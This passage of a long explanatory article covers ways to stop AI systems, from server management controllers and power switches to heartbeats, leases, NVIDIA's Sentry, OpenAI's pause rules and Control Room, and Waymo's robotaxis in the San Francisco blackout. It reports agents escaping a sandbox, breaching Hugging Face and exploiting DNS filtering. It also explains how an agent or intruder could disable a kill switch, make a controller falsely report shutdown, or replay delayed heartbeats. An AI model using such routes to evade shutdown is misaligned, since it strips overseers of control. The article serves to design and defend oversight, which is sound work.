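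The controller is a computer with its own firmware, user accounts and bugs. AMI's MegaRAC, controller firmware used in servers from several manufacturers, had a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. An intruder with that access could block a power-off, switch a server back on, or shut down thousands of healthy machines.

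Many servers also let an administrator on the main operating system send commands to the controller and create accounts on it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether agents that can escape their limits could also turn off a kill switch. On a server configured this way, an agent that gained administrator rights could well do so.

Operators can reduce the risk by blocking commands from the server to its controller, putting the controllers on a separate network and accepting only verified firmware. They should also confirm shutdowns independently, for example with a meter on the server's power cable, because a compromised controller can report that a running server is off.

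The next switch outward is in the rack. Many racks have power strips with a relay for each outlet, and an operator can open these relays over the network. Once a relay opens, the server's power supply runs out of stored energy in a few hundredths of a second, whatever the server's management controller does. However, the strip has its own networked controller, which also needs protection. A manual breaker avoids this problem but is slower, because someone has to walk to the rack.

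A single relay is often not enough to cut power to a server, because servers commonly have two power supplies on separate feeds and the operator has to cut both. Some racks also contain batteries that take over when the feed fails, so opening a switch upstream of the batteries leaves the equipment running until they are empty.

Restoring power can undo the stop. A server setting determines whether the machine stays off when power returns, starts up, or goes back to its previous state. Unless the operator has configured the server to stay off, closing the breaker may restart the looping harness.

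Sudden power cuts also destroy recent work. Storage devices often hold new data in temporary memory before writing it permanently, and they can lose that data unless a small battery or capacitor gives them time to finish. A training run loses everything since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. If a run on 10,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an unplanned cut wastes 15 minutes on average, or 2,500 accelerator-hours. This loss is expensive, but the operator can calculate it in advance and decide when to accept it.

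### The emergency power-off of a data hall

An emergency power-off (EPO) cuts power to a whole data hall or a zone within it. It is mainly meant to protect people in a fire or an electrical accident, including firefighters who may have to work among live equipment. Pressing the button trips the breakers that supply the room, disconnects the backup batteries from the equipment and shuts down the cooling system. Cutting the power typically takes less than a second.

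People have triggered many EPO systems by accident. Visitors have mistaken the button for a door release, and contractors have set it off during maintenance. In January 2005, somebody pressed the button at a Seattle data centre that housed the blogging service LiveJournal, and the site went offline. Restoring a hall takes much longer than shutting it down, because staff have to find the cause, reset the breakers and bring the equipment back in stages to avoid overloading the supply.

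Operators have added covers, signs and alarms that sound when somebody lifts the cover. Many have also wired the button so that the circuit needs current to trip the breakers. A broken wire then leaves the hall running, whereas it would stop a factory machine with a fail-safe circuit. This wiring prevents some false trips, but nobody can tell that a button has failed until somebody tests it.

The US National Electrical Code also changed. Article 645, which covers computer rooms, requires a means of disconnecting both the electronics and the cooling. Older editions placed the controls at the main exit doors, where people leaving could easily press them by mistake. The 2011 edition allows other approved locations if authorised staff and emergency responders can readily reach them in a fire.

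The same edition exempts certain critical data systems from the requirement for remote shut-off controls. To qualify, the operator must have an approved procedure for cutting power and airflow, and qualified staff must always be available to meet emergency responders. The room also needs smoke detection, suitable fire suppression and suitable cables under any raised floor. Article 645 is optional. It permits more flexible wiring in rooms that meet its conditions, but designers who follow the code's general wiring rules instead don't need its EPO.

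Some data halls therefore legally have no single button that cuts all the power. Lawmakers who want AI companies to be able to shut down a hall can't assume that the equipment is already there. Where a staffed procedure has replaced the button, shutdown takes longer, and its speed depends on how often the staff practise. Even a working EPO cuts power to the whole hall, which is far too broad a response to one faulty agent.

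### Disconnecting the network

Disconnecting the network isolates a system without switching it off. This works for the looping harness because no further payment instruction can reach the bank. Someone at the rack can unplug a cable in seconds. An operator elsewhere can disable the port on the network switch even faster, but that depends on the switch's software and on the operator's connection to it.

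To disconnect a system completely, the operator has to find every link, because a server may have separate connections for ordinary traffic, storage and management, and accelerators often have fast links to one another. Guillotine's design includes an electromechanical switch that physically disconnects the network cables, so that no software setting can restore the connection. The cables stay intact at this stage, and the design calls for damaging them only in more severe cases.

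Disconnecting the network leaves everything in memory intact, which is useful for investigators. But the harness also keeps running, and if it queues failed payments to send later, it could send them all when the network comes back. The operator should stop the harness and clear its queue before restoring the connection.

The speeds in the table are typical figures for the switching step alone. They leave out detection, the decision, confirmation and the time it takes a person to reach a switch.

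| Stop | What stops | What it relies on | Speed | What survives | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interrupt | The program that the routine ends | Unmasked interrupts and an intact routine | Microseconds to start the routine | Other programs, files | Restart the program |
| Non-maskable interrupt | One program or the whole processor, depending on the routine | An intact routine | Microseconds to start the routine | Files, often memory | Resume or restart |
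| Processor reset | All software on the main processor | The reset circuit, and a block on restarting | Microseconds | Files, possibly traces in memory | Happens by itself unless blocked |
| Accelerator reset | The model's computation | Usually the driver and operating system | Seconds | Files, but not the loaded weights | Reload the weights |
| Out-of-band power-off | One server | The management controller and its network | Seconds | Files, the controller itself | Send a command to the controller |
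| Rack power switch | One server or rack | A switch on every feed, after any battery | Under a second | Files, battery-backed storage buffers | Close the switch; servers may start by themselves |
| Emergency power-off | A hall or zone, with its cooling | The button circuit, breakers and battery disconnect | Under a second | Files, battery-backed storage buffers | Restore power in stages |
| Network disconnection | Traffic in and out | Finding and cutting every link | Under a second remotely, longer by hand | Everything, including the running program | Reconnect, after clearing any backlog |

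### NVIDIA Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA launched Sentry, security software that acts on an agent's connections from separate hardware. News reports called it a kill switch. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic). NVIDIA (2026) presents Sentry as an independent watchdog alongside OpenShell, the company's sandbox software for agents. OpenShell runs on the server's main processor, so Sentry should still work if an agent escapes the sandbox.

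In NVIDIA's design, the harness runs on the main processor and BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, so every exchange between the harness and the model has to pass through BlueField-4. An October technical post by NVIDIA (2026) describes a gateway called DOCA Tower, which inspects the agent's traffic in both directions. Sentry applies the operator's access rules to this traffic without relying on the agent to report its own behaviour.

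Sentry also uses a component called Argus to check the server's memory for signs of tampering. An archived edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus as a sensor that passes events and alerts to other security tools. According to the guide, administrators should change a memory setting on the server if Argus can't read the memory. In that edition, at least, the sensor ran on separate hardware but still depended on the configuration of the server it monitored.

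According to NVIDIA's launch announcement, if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds", but the summary at the top mentions only quarantine. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German news report, describes the intervention as blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication, and places these functions on the BlueField unit, not the GPU.

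"Quarantine" is a more accurate word for this mechanism than the popular "kill switch". An agent that can't reach its model can't get its next step, which in practice stops most of its work. But blocking the connection doesn't itself end the harness or any programs the agent has started on the server. It also doesn't halt a GPU or cut power, and the model can keep serving other agents. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the popular term in its headline but describes Sentry in the text as a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

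The figure of milliseconds comes from NVIDIA itself and applies to an agent that tries to cross a boundary. The looping harness might never try this, because each payment goes to a permitted bank with a valid token. Sentry could catch it if the operator had written a rule limiting repeated payments or one of the AI models that can assist Sentry recognised the pattern. Hardwareluxx leaves open how reliably the system can recognise unwanted behaviour.

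People may also need to revoke an agent's access even when it has broken no rule. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a connection to ServiceNow software lets businesses do this within seconds.

Sentry's position in the network also limits what it can block. WWT, a company that sells such systems, notes that GPUs in the same rack exchange data over links that don't pass through a data processing unit. Sentry can therefore cut an agent off from a model but can't interrupt the traffic between the GPUs running the model.

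In September, NVIDIA described the platform as a reference design that other companies can build on, and in October it announced that the expanded version was available. The platform's protection depends on how closely an installation follows that design. If a technician adds a second network connection, traffic can reach the model without passing through BlueField-4. NVIDIA also supplies the accelerators, the main processor and the watchdog, so a flaw in shared firmware or signing keys could affect all three.

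## Dead-man switches and heartbeat signals

A dead-man switch lets a machine run only while a signal from its overseer keeps arriving. The machine therefore stops if the network link fails or the only engineer on duty collapses. With a power-off command or an emergency button, it would keep running in those cases, because the command must reach the server's management controller and somebody must press the button.

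The switch needs a timer that restarts whenever the signal arrives and a mechanism that stops the machine when the timer runs out. Both must be on the machine's side of the link so that they still work when the link is down. With an ordinary alarm, by contrast, silence means that all is well, so a broken alarm looks the same as a working one that has not been triggered.

A dead-man switch detects the loss of oversight but not misbehaviour. An agent that sends wrong payments will keep sending them as long as the heartbeat signal arrives, so the operator still needs other ways to stop it.

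### From the held pedal to the Sifa

On steam locomotives, a second person, the fireman, could almost always stop the train if the driver fell ill. Electric trams and trains made it practical to drive alone, and manufacturers began fitting handles and pedals that the driver had to hold down. Letting go cut the power and applied the emergency brake. The device first came into wide use on the Birney Safety Car, an American tram designed for one operator.

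A dead-man pedal that stays down shows only that something is pressing on it. In 2003, a train derailed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, after its driver had a fatal heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. People also bypass such devices on purpose. Motorboats have a cord that stops the engine if the driver falls overboard, and some owners tie it to the boat for convenience.

Railways responded with designs that require repeated action. The German version is the Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit. The driver usually holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds, so a weight left on the pedal can't keep the train running. If the driver doesn't release it in time, a lamp lights up, and then a buzzer sounds for a few seconds. If the driver still doesn't react, the train brakes automatically shortly afterwards.

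The interval is a compromise. At 160 km/h, a train covers about 1.3 km in 30 seconds, before the lamp lights up. A shorter interval would reduce that distance but give the driver more to do.

Repeated action doesn't guarantee attention either. East Germany had serious accidents in which drivers fell asleep but the pedal somehow kept moving. Its railway then introduced a version of the Sifa in which a light comes on at random times and distances, and the driver has to press a button when it does. Drivers also have to test the Sifa before using a train, much like the proof tests that process plants require.

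### Watchdogs, heartbeats and leases

Computers use three mechanisms similar to the dead-man pedal. The simplest is the watchdog timer, a hardware counter that counts down from a fixed value. The software must reset it before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the resets stop and the watchdog restarts the processor.

A watchdog won't stop the looping harness from the earlier example if the instruction that resets the watchdog's counter is inside the loop. Programmers therefore put that instruction at a point the program reaches only after completing its normal cycle of work. Some watchdogs also act if the counter is reset too early, which can happen when a program is stuck in a short loop. As with any other reset, the machine will restart after a watchdog resets it unless something blocks the restart.

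A heartbeat is a short message sent over a link at fixed intervals. The receiver restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer reaches its limit, the receiver treats the sender as lost, although the link may have failed instead. In a dead-man switch for an AI system, the overseers' equipment sends the heartbeat and the system's stop path receives it. A heartbeat in the other direction can show the overseers that the system is running, but losing it doesn't stop anything by itself.

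A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it. For example, the overseers' server could allow a cluster to run a model for 60 seconds, and the cluster could ask for a renewal every 20 seconds. If no renewal arrives, the cluster must stop when the 60 seconds end. Unlike a simple heartbeat, a lease gives both sides a deadline. After that deadline, the overseers can assume that a cluster that obeys its lease has stopped, even if they can't reach it.

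The two sides measure those 60 seconds on different clocks. The clocks don't have to show the same time of day, but one may run faster than the other. The cluster therefore counts from the moment it sent its request, not from the moment the reply arrived, so a slow reply can't lengthen the lease. The server adds a margin before it treats the lease as over. If either clock can gain or lose at most one part in 10,000, the worst case is a slow clock in the cluster and a fast one in the server:

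margin ≈ 2 × 0.0001 × 60 = 0.012 seconds

For a lease of one day, the margin is about 17 seconds.

A frozen program is a bigger problem than a drifting clock. Suppose a harness checks its lease, finds five seconds left and prepares a payment, but the operating system then suspends the harness for a minute. When it resumes, it sends the payment on an expired lease. The receiving system can prevent this if each new lease has a higher number than the last and every request includes its lease number. The receiver then rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has received. If nobody has taken out a new lease, there is no higher number to compare against, so the receiver also has to check the expiry time itself. Both checks serve the same purpose as the fence in Zhu and Wang's test.

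### Switching off a silent machine

Operators of computer clusters have long had to decide what to do when a machine stops sending heartbeats. Suppose two servers can reach the same database, but only one may write to it at a time. If the active server's heartbeats stop, the standby can't detect whether that server has crashed or only lost its network link. If the standby takes over while the active server is still writing, the two can corrupt the data.

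Cluster software prevents this by fencing, which means cutting off the silent server before giving its work to another. In clusters of three or more, the remaining servers first check that they form a majority, so that two halves of a divided cluster don't switch each other off. They then order a power-off through the silent server's management controller or the power strip in its rack. Another server takes over the work only after the power-off is confirmed, and until then the work stays stopped. Engineers call the method STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head".

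A cluster can fail to confirm that a server is off even when it is. A server that loses its power supply usually loses its management controller too, so the controller can't respond. Some clusters therefore also give each server a watchdog that resets the server if it loses contact with the others. The remaining servers wait slightly longer than the watchdog's time limit before taking over.

Operators of AI agents face the same danger. If they lose contact with the supplier-payment agent and immediately start a replacement, both agents may pay the same invoices.

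### What a heartbeat proves

An automatic heartbeat proves that the link works and that a program is running, but not that a person is watching, although people may take it as evidence of that too. A timer on the overseers' console can send a message every ten seconds even when the staff are asleep or at home.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it works, even if the monitor that checks the agent's actions may have crashed. Designers can get better evidence by having the monitor itself send the heartbeat, and only after it has processed the agent's latest records. They can also insert a fake violation from time to time and withhold the heartbeat if the monitor misses it.

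Only a person's action can show that a person is there, but asking for it often burdens staff and causes needless shutdowns. If the engineer on duty has to confirm every 30 minutes, day and night, that makes 17,520 confirmations a year. If the staff miss one in 1,000, the system stops about 18 times a year when nothing is wrong.

The engineer may also learn to click without looking, or write a script that clicks, so that the signal no longer shows that a person is paying attention. A question about the agent's recent activity, such as how many payments it made in the last hour, is harder to answer out of habit, though a script could still look up the answer. An operator can reasonably combine an automatic heartbeat every few seconds, which detects technical failures, with a much less frequent confirmation from a person.

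### Forged and recorded heartbeats

An intruder or the AI system itself can keep the switch from acting if it can produce the heartbeat, so each message needs authentication, such as a digital signature. The overseers sign each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key, which can't create signatures. This is safer than a shared secret key because the receiver is close to the AI system, and an intruder there might steal the key.

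A signature doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Numbering the messages and rejecting repeated numbers stops simple replay, but an attacker who controls the link can still defeat this check by delaying messages.

Suppose the overseers send a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the system stops after 30 seconds of silence. An attacker intercepts the messages and passes on one every 20 seconds, which is often enough to keep the system running. After an hour, the overseers have sent 360 messages and the receiver has accepted 180. The attacker holds the other 180, all of them genuine. If the overseers stop sending heartbeats, the attacker can release the held messages at the same rate and keep the system running for another hour.

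To prevent this, the receiver can send the overseers a new random number each time and accept only a signed reply that contains that number and arrives within the time limit. The receiver will then reject stored messages because they contain the wrong numbers.

An attacker can still block the messages, but this stops the system. Blocking messages to Forzani's kill switch keeps the chip running, because that switch needs a message to stop it. The dead-man switch is therefore better at preventing an attacker from keeping a system running, but it gives the attacker an easy way to shut down a service. If a sudden stop would be dangerous, the system needs to do something else when messages stop arriving.

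### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Networks lose messages even without an attack, so a switch that acts on the first missing heartbeat will often stop a healthy system, and one that waits for many missing heartbeats will act late.

Take a heartbeat every 10 seconds, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing each one. A year has about 3,153,600 such heartbeats. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is one in a billion:

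false trips with one miss: 3,153,600 × 0.001 ≈ 3,150 a year

false trips with three misses: 3,153,600 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.003 a year

| Missed heartbeats before a stop | Silence noticed within | False trips a year, one link | False trips a year, 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 3,150 | 3.15 million |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 3.2 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 0.003 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 0.000003 | 0.003 |

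Waiting for three missed heartbeats instead of one takes 20 seconds longer but reduces false trips from almost nine a day to about one every 300 years. An operator with 1,000 separate links would still have about three false trips a year, so a fleet may need to wait for a fourth miss. The times include detection and decision, but not message delays or the time the switch takes to act.

The same formula overstates the benefit of faster heartbeats because it assumes that losses are independent. With one heartbeat a second and a stop after four misses, the system detects silence within 4 seconds, and the calculated rate of false trips falls to about 0.00003 a year, which is unrealistically low.

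### Outages that remove many heartbeats at once

Real losses often come in groups. A restarting network switch or an unplugged cable removes every heartbeat until the link returns. If the link still loses 1 in 1,000 heartbeats on average, but all the losses come from one-minute outages that each remove six in a row, it has about 526 outages a year. Every outage triggers the dead-man switch, which is more than 150,000 times the calculated rate for three misses.

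One five-minute outage a year removes only 30 of more than three million heartbeats, which barely changes the average, but it causes one false trip a year instead of one every 300 years. An operator should therefore measure how long outages last and set the limit above the common ones. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help a system survive an outage longer than the limit.

Some outages last longer than any useful limit. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were badly degraded or unavailable for more than four hours after the company rolled out new telemetry software, which collects measurements from its servers. A heartbeat that relied on the affected systems could have missed more than 1,500 messages in a row. A switch that tolerated that many missed messages would leave an AI system without oversight for the same four hours.

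The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 lasted about 24 hours, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines because lawyers couldn't reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. A human confirmation that required an emailed code would have failed too, even if the link between the overseers and the AI system had worked perfectly.

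A second link helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each link has one five-minute outage a year and the system stops only when both are silent. If the outages are unrelated, they overlap about once in 50,000 years. If one outage in 20 has a common cause and affects both links, the system stops about once in 20 years. Two links that share a network provider or rely on the same login service may be little more reliable than one.

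A common cause can also trigger many false trips at once. If 1,000 AI systems rely on one heartbeat server and that server fails, all 1,000 stop and the operator has to restart them.

### Guillotine's heartbeat

Guillotine, a supervisory system that exists only as a design, shuts itself down when its supervisor cores stop receiving heartbeats from the control console. Heartbeats run in both directions over dedicated lines, so the system also goes offline if the console stops receiving them from the cores.

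Mickens and colleagues don't specify the heartbeat interval or how many misses to allow. Taken literally, their rule stops the system after a single missed heartbeat. A short dedicated line should lose far fewer messages than the network in the table, but each false trip would be hard to reverse, because five of seven administrators have to agree before the system returns to a less restricted state. Allowing a second or third miss would delay the response by only a few intervals.

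The design also relies on the console to coordinate the switches that disconnect the cables. Mickens and colleagues don't explain what operates these switches if the heartbeat stops because the console has failed. A relay that stays closed only while it receives the heartbeat would solve this, just as a loss of current releases a reactor's control rods.

The heartbeats come from machines, so Guillotine would keep running even if none of the seven administrators were watching.

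### OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then adopted a rule that an unresolved alert should lead to a pause. Under the plan of action in its technical report on the incident, monitors examine the agents' available reasoning and their actions. The most severe alerts, such as for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

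Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it as in an ordinary alarm procedure. This removes the temptation to keep investigating while an agent is uncontained.

The 30 minutes in the rule are easy to confuse with two other figures. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. It is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If each step took the full 30 minutes, an agent could act for 90 minutes before staff had to pause it.

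The rule also needs a working monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. For the more capable Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the inference being monitored. If the monitor fails without raising an alert, the 30-minute period never begins, but a dead-man switch would stop the run when the monitor's heartbeat signal ceased.

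In August, the rule also relied on people to carry out the pause, and OpenAI was still working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when paged staff didn't respond. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Detection has since improved, at least in OpenAI's own tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. Detecting a known case is easier than detecting a new one, and the replay didn't test whether people would have acted on the alert.

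A case in September did test this. An agent in training exploited a weakness in its sandbox's DNS filtering, which is supposed to block lookups of outside internet addresses, and queried an external chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and there was confusion over whether to stop it. Staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

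A switch that acts only when nobody answers the page wouldn't have helped, because somebody answered within three minutes. The decision needed a deadline too. If the alert was in the most severe class, the August rule set one by calling for a pause after 30 minutes, but nothing enforced it.

OpenAI announced a stronger mechanism, Control Room, on 9 November, which works much like a lease. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the steps. A central service gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone or something has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission. The engines rely on stored permissions to handle the volume of requests, so a stopped job can continue for up to 35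 seconds, according to OpenAI.

If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines refuse all requests, which stops the models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that at launch this applied only to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company has accepted the risk of false trips, since an outage like the one in December 2024 could halt all the research that depends on the service. Models that serve customers run on separate infrastructure with its own means of shutting them down.

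A permission from Control Room shows that the service is working and has no stop order for the job, but not that anyone has resolved an alert. In the September case, Control Room would have kept granting permission while the staff were undecided, unless the monitoring system had issued a stop order. OpenAI could fix this by making the permission expire 30 minutes after a severe alert unless a named person has signed a statement that the alert was false.

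## Safe defaults when contact with the overseers is lost

A dead-man switch detects that the overseers have gone silent. Designers have to decide beforehand what the system does next, because nobody can instruct it once contact is lost. Cutting the power is a good response for some AI systems but dangerous for others.

### Safe states

A system's safe state depends on which danger the designers want to prevent. When the power fails, a fire exit should unlock so that people can get out, but a bank vault should stay locked.

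A fail-operational system, unlike a fail-safe one, keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Some aircraft carry three copies of a navigation system for this reason. If one copy disagrees with the other two, the electronics ignore it and the flight continues.

A training run is easy to make fail-safe. Cutting the power loses the work done since the last checkpoint, an average of 2,500 accelerator-hours in the earlier example. That costs money, but nobody outside the company depends on the run from one hour to the next. If the system has time to save a checkpoint first, it loses almost no work.

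An agent halfway through a database change is harder to stop. Suppose it has deleted suppliers' old account numbers but not yet written the new ones. Databases partly solve this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops partway through a transaction, the database undoes the changes already made. But a transaction usually covers a single database, so it doesn't help an agent that has updated the company's ledger but not yet the bank's records. The safe state is the nearest point at which all the records agree. The harness can reach it by finishing or undoing the current step, while a separate timer cuts the power if this takes too long.

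If a model that sorts a hospital's scans by urgency stops, the scans queue in order of arrival, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage may wait behind a dozen routine cases. The longer the model is off, the more patients this affects.

A vehicle in traffic can't stop instantly. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, and if a switch cut the power to its driving computer, nothing would steer it. The car has to be fail-operational until it stops, and where it stops matters too. On some German railway lines with long tunnels, the driver can override an emergency brake pulled by a passenger and take the train into the open first, because a fire is far more dangerous inside a tunnel.

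### Loss of monitoring and loss of command

Overseers need one connection to receive reports from a system and another to send it commands, and either can fail while the other still works. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) calls the connection that carries commands to a drone the uplink and the one that carries its status reports the downlink. Losing either counts as a lost link.

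If overseers can no longer monitor an AI system but can still send it commands, they can order it to stop, though they can't see whether it did. They have to decide what to do, because they will notice that the system's reports have stopped, and the system may not. They could first forbid any action that the system can't undo, then order a stop if the reports don't resume within a set time.

Losing only the ability to send commands is worse, because the overseers may watch the agent send wrong payments and be unable to intervene over the usual link. They can try another stop path, such as the server's management controller, but the system should also go to its safe state without a command.

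The system can't tell whether the overseers have lost only the ability to command it or the ability to monitor it as well. Any acknowledgement of its reports would arrive over the same link as the commands, so when that link goes silent, the system has no evidence that anybody is watching and should assume that nobody is.

| What has failed | What the overseers can still do | Reasonable default |
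|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Send commands without seeing the result | Overseers forbid irreversible actions, then order a stop after a time limit |
| Command | Watch, and try another stop path | System goes to its safe state by itself |
| Both | Try another stop path without seeing the result | The same, and the system stays there until the overseers have checked it |

In the table, the safe state for the training run is a full stop, while for the hospital model it may be a limited service that sorts scans but can't change patient records.

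### How drones and automated cars choose

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so its operators program a complete procedure for lost contact into it before take-off. The FAA requires this procedure to include at least a route, altitudes, points where the drone can circle, and arrangements for communication. It must also name places where the drone can deliberately end its flight, possibly destroying itself, if nobody can recover it.

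Many drones also switch their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, to the code 7400, so controllers know that the pilot has lost contact with the aircraft. Controllers look up the drone's procedure for lost contact, which the FAA wants at their desks in its simplest form, and keep other aircraft out of the way. If the drone leaves its programmed route, they handle it under their emergency rules. The UK has joined the US in using the code, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, though it isn't yet a worldwide standard. *Guidance Material* (2023), from the aviation standards body RTCA, recommends ways to make the procedures themselves more uniform.

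An AI agent could use both parts of this arrangement. Its developers could give it a short list of steps to take when it loses contact, and the harness could mark every request the agent sends during that time as unsupervised. The bank in the supplier example could then hold any payment marked this way.

A programmed default can also fail. Small drones commonly fly home when they lose their control link, but they need satellite positioning to find the way. The training company Pilot Institute warns that if a drone loses both, the return function may not start and the drone tends to drift.

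For automated road vehicles, the engineering association SAE International defines a "minimal-risk condition" in its standard J3016. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some cars can prompt a standby driver to take over, but a driverless car has to reach this condition by itself. The standard doesn't specify how, so the car may stop in its lane, pull off the road or drive back to its depot. Stopping in the lane is the easiest option for a damaged car but the most dangerous for traffic behind it.

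### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and it waited until it received an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its first account of the day, the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

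Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a response. Fortune describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of a junction, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

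Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. For a waiting car, though, an overloaded remote worker has the same effect as a lost connection. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 workers each answer one request a minute. At 30 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After eight minutes, 80 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to answer; after half an hour, it takes seven and a half. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stopped that the rest send no more than 40 requests a minute.

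Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which reports on a hearing in March. The operators answer questions and give the cars guidance, and a Waymo manager told the hearing that the company can add more when demand rises. But San Francisco's deputy fire chief said the operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so his crews have to.

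At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to park or return to their depots in waves. This ended new trips but did not immediately clear the streets. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's answer to Waymo's filing, shows that reports about the cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Waymo's chief executive texted the mayor at 8:24 pm that all cars were parked or on their way back, and that the obstructions he had reported had cleared before 7 pm. The city received this confirmation of the stop almost three and a half hours after the surge in requests.

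Waymo logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, under the regulator's definition, couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. In its summary of the hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car can stop several times. Roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two more that police or firefighters had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

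Waiting kept the risk near each car low, since a stationary car is unlikely to run anybody over, but it endangered people elsewhere. According to SFMTA, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third before more crews could get in. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to the company's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. SFMTA concedes that its records can't neatly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

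Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. The company also told the hearing that it had revised its procedures for power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents. It gave no staffing numbers, however, and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

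These measures reduce the number of questions and speed up the answers. Waymo doesn't mention in its accounts a time limit after which a car that gets no answer leaves the junction and parks by itself. Such a limit would help in emergencies that nobody has marked on a map. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations.

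During holiday gridlock in July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car therefore can't wait in traffic indefinitely, because waiting uses up the energy it needs to get out of the way. On 18 November, flooded streets stopped several cars, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

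### A rule for stopping on silence

Designers can compare the two possible mistakes, stopping a healthy system and leaving a misbehaving one running. The system should stop on silence if

p × H > C

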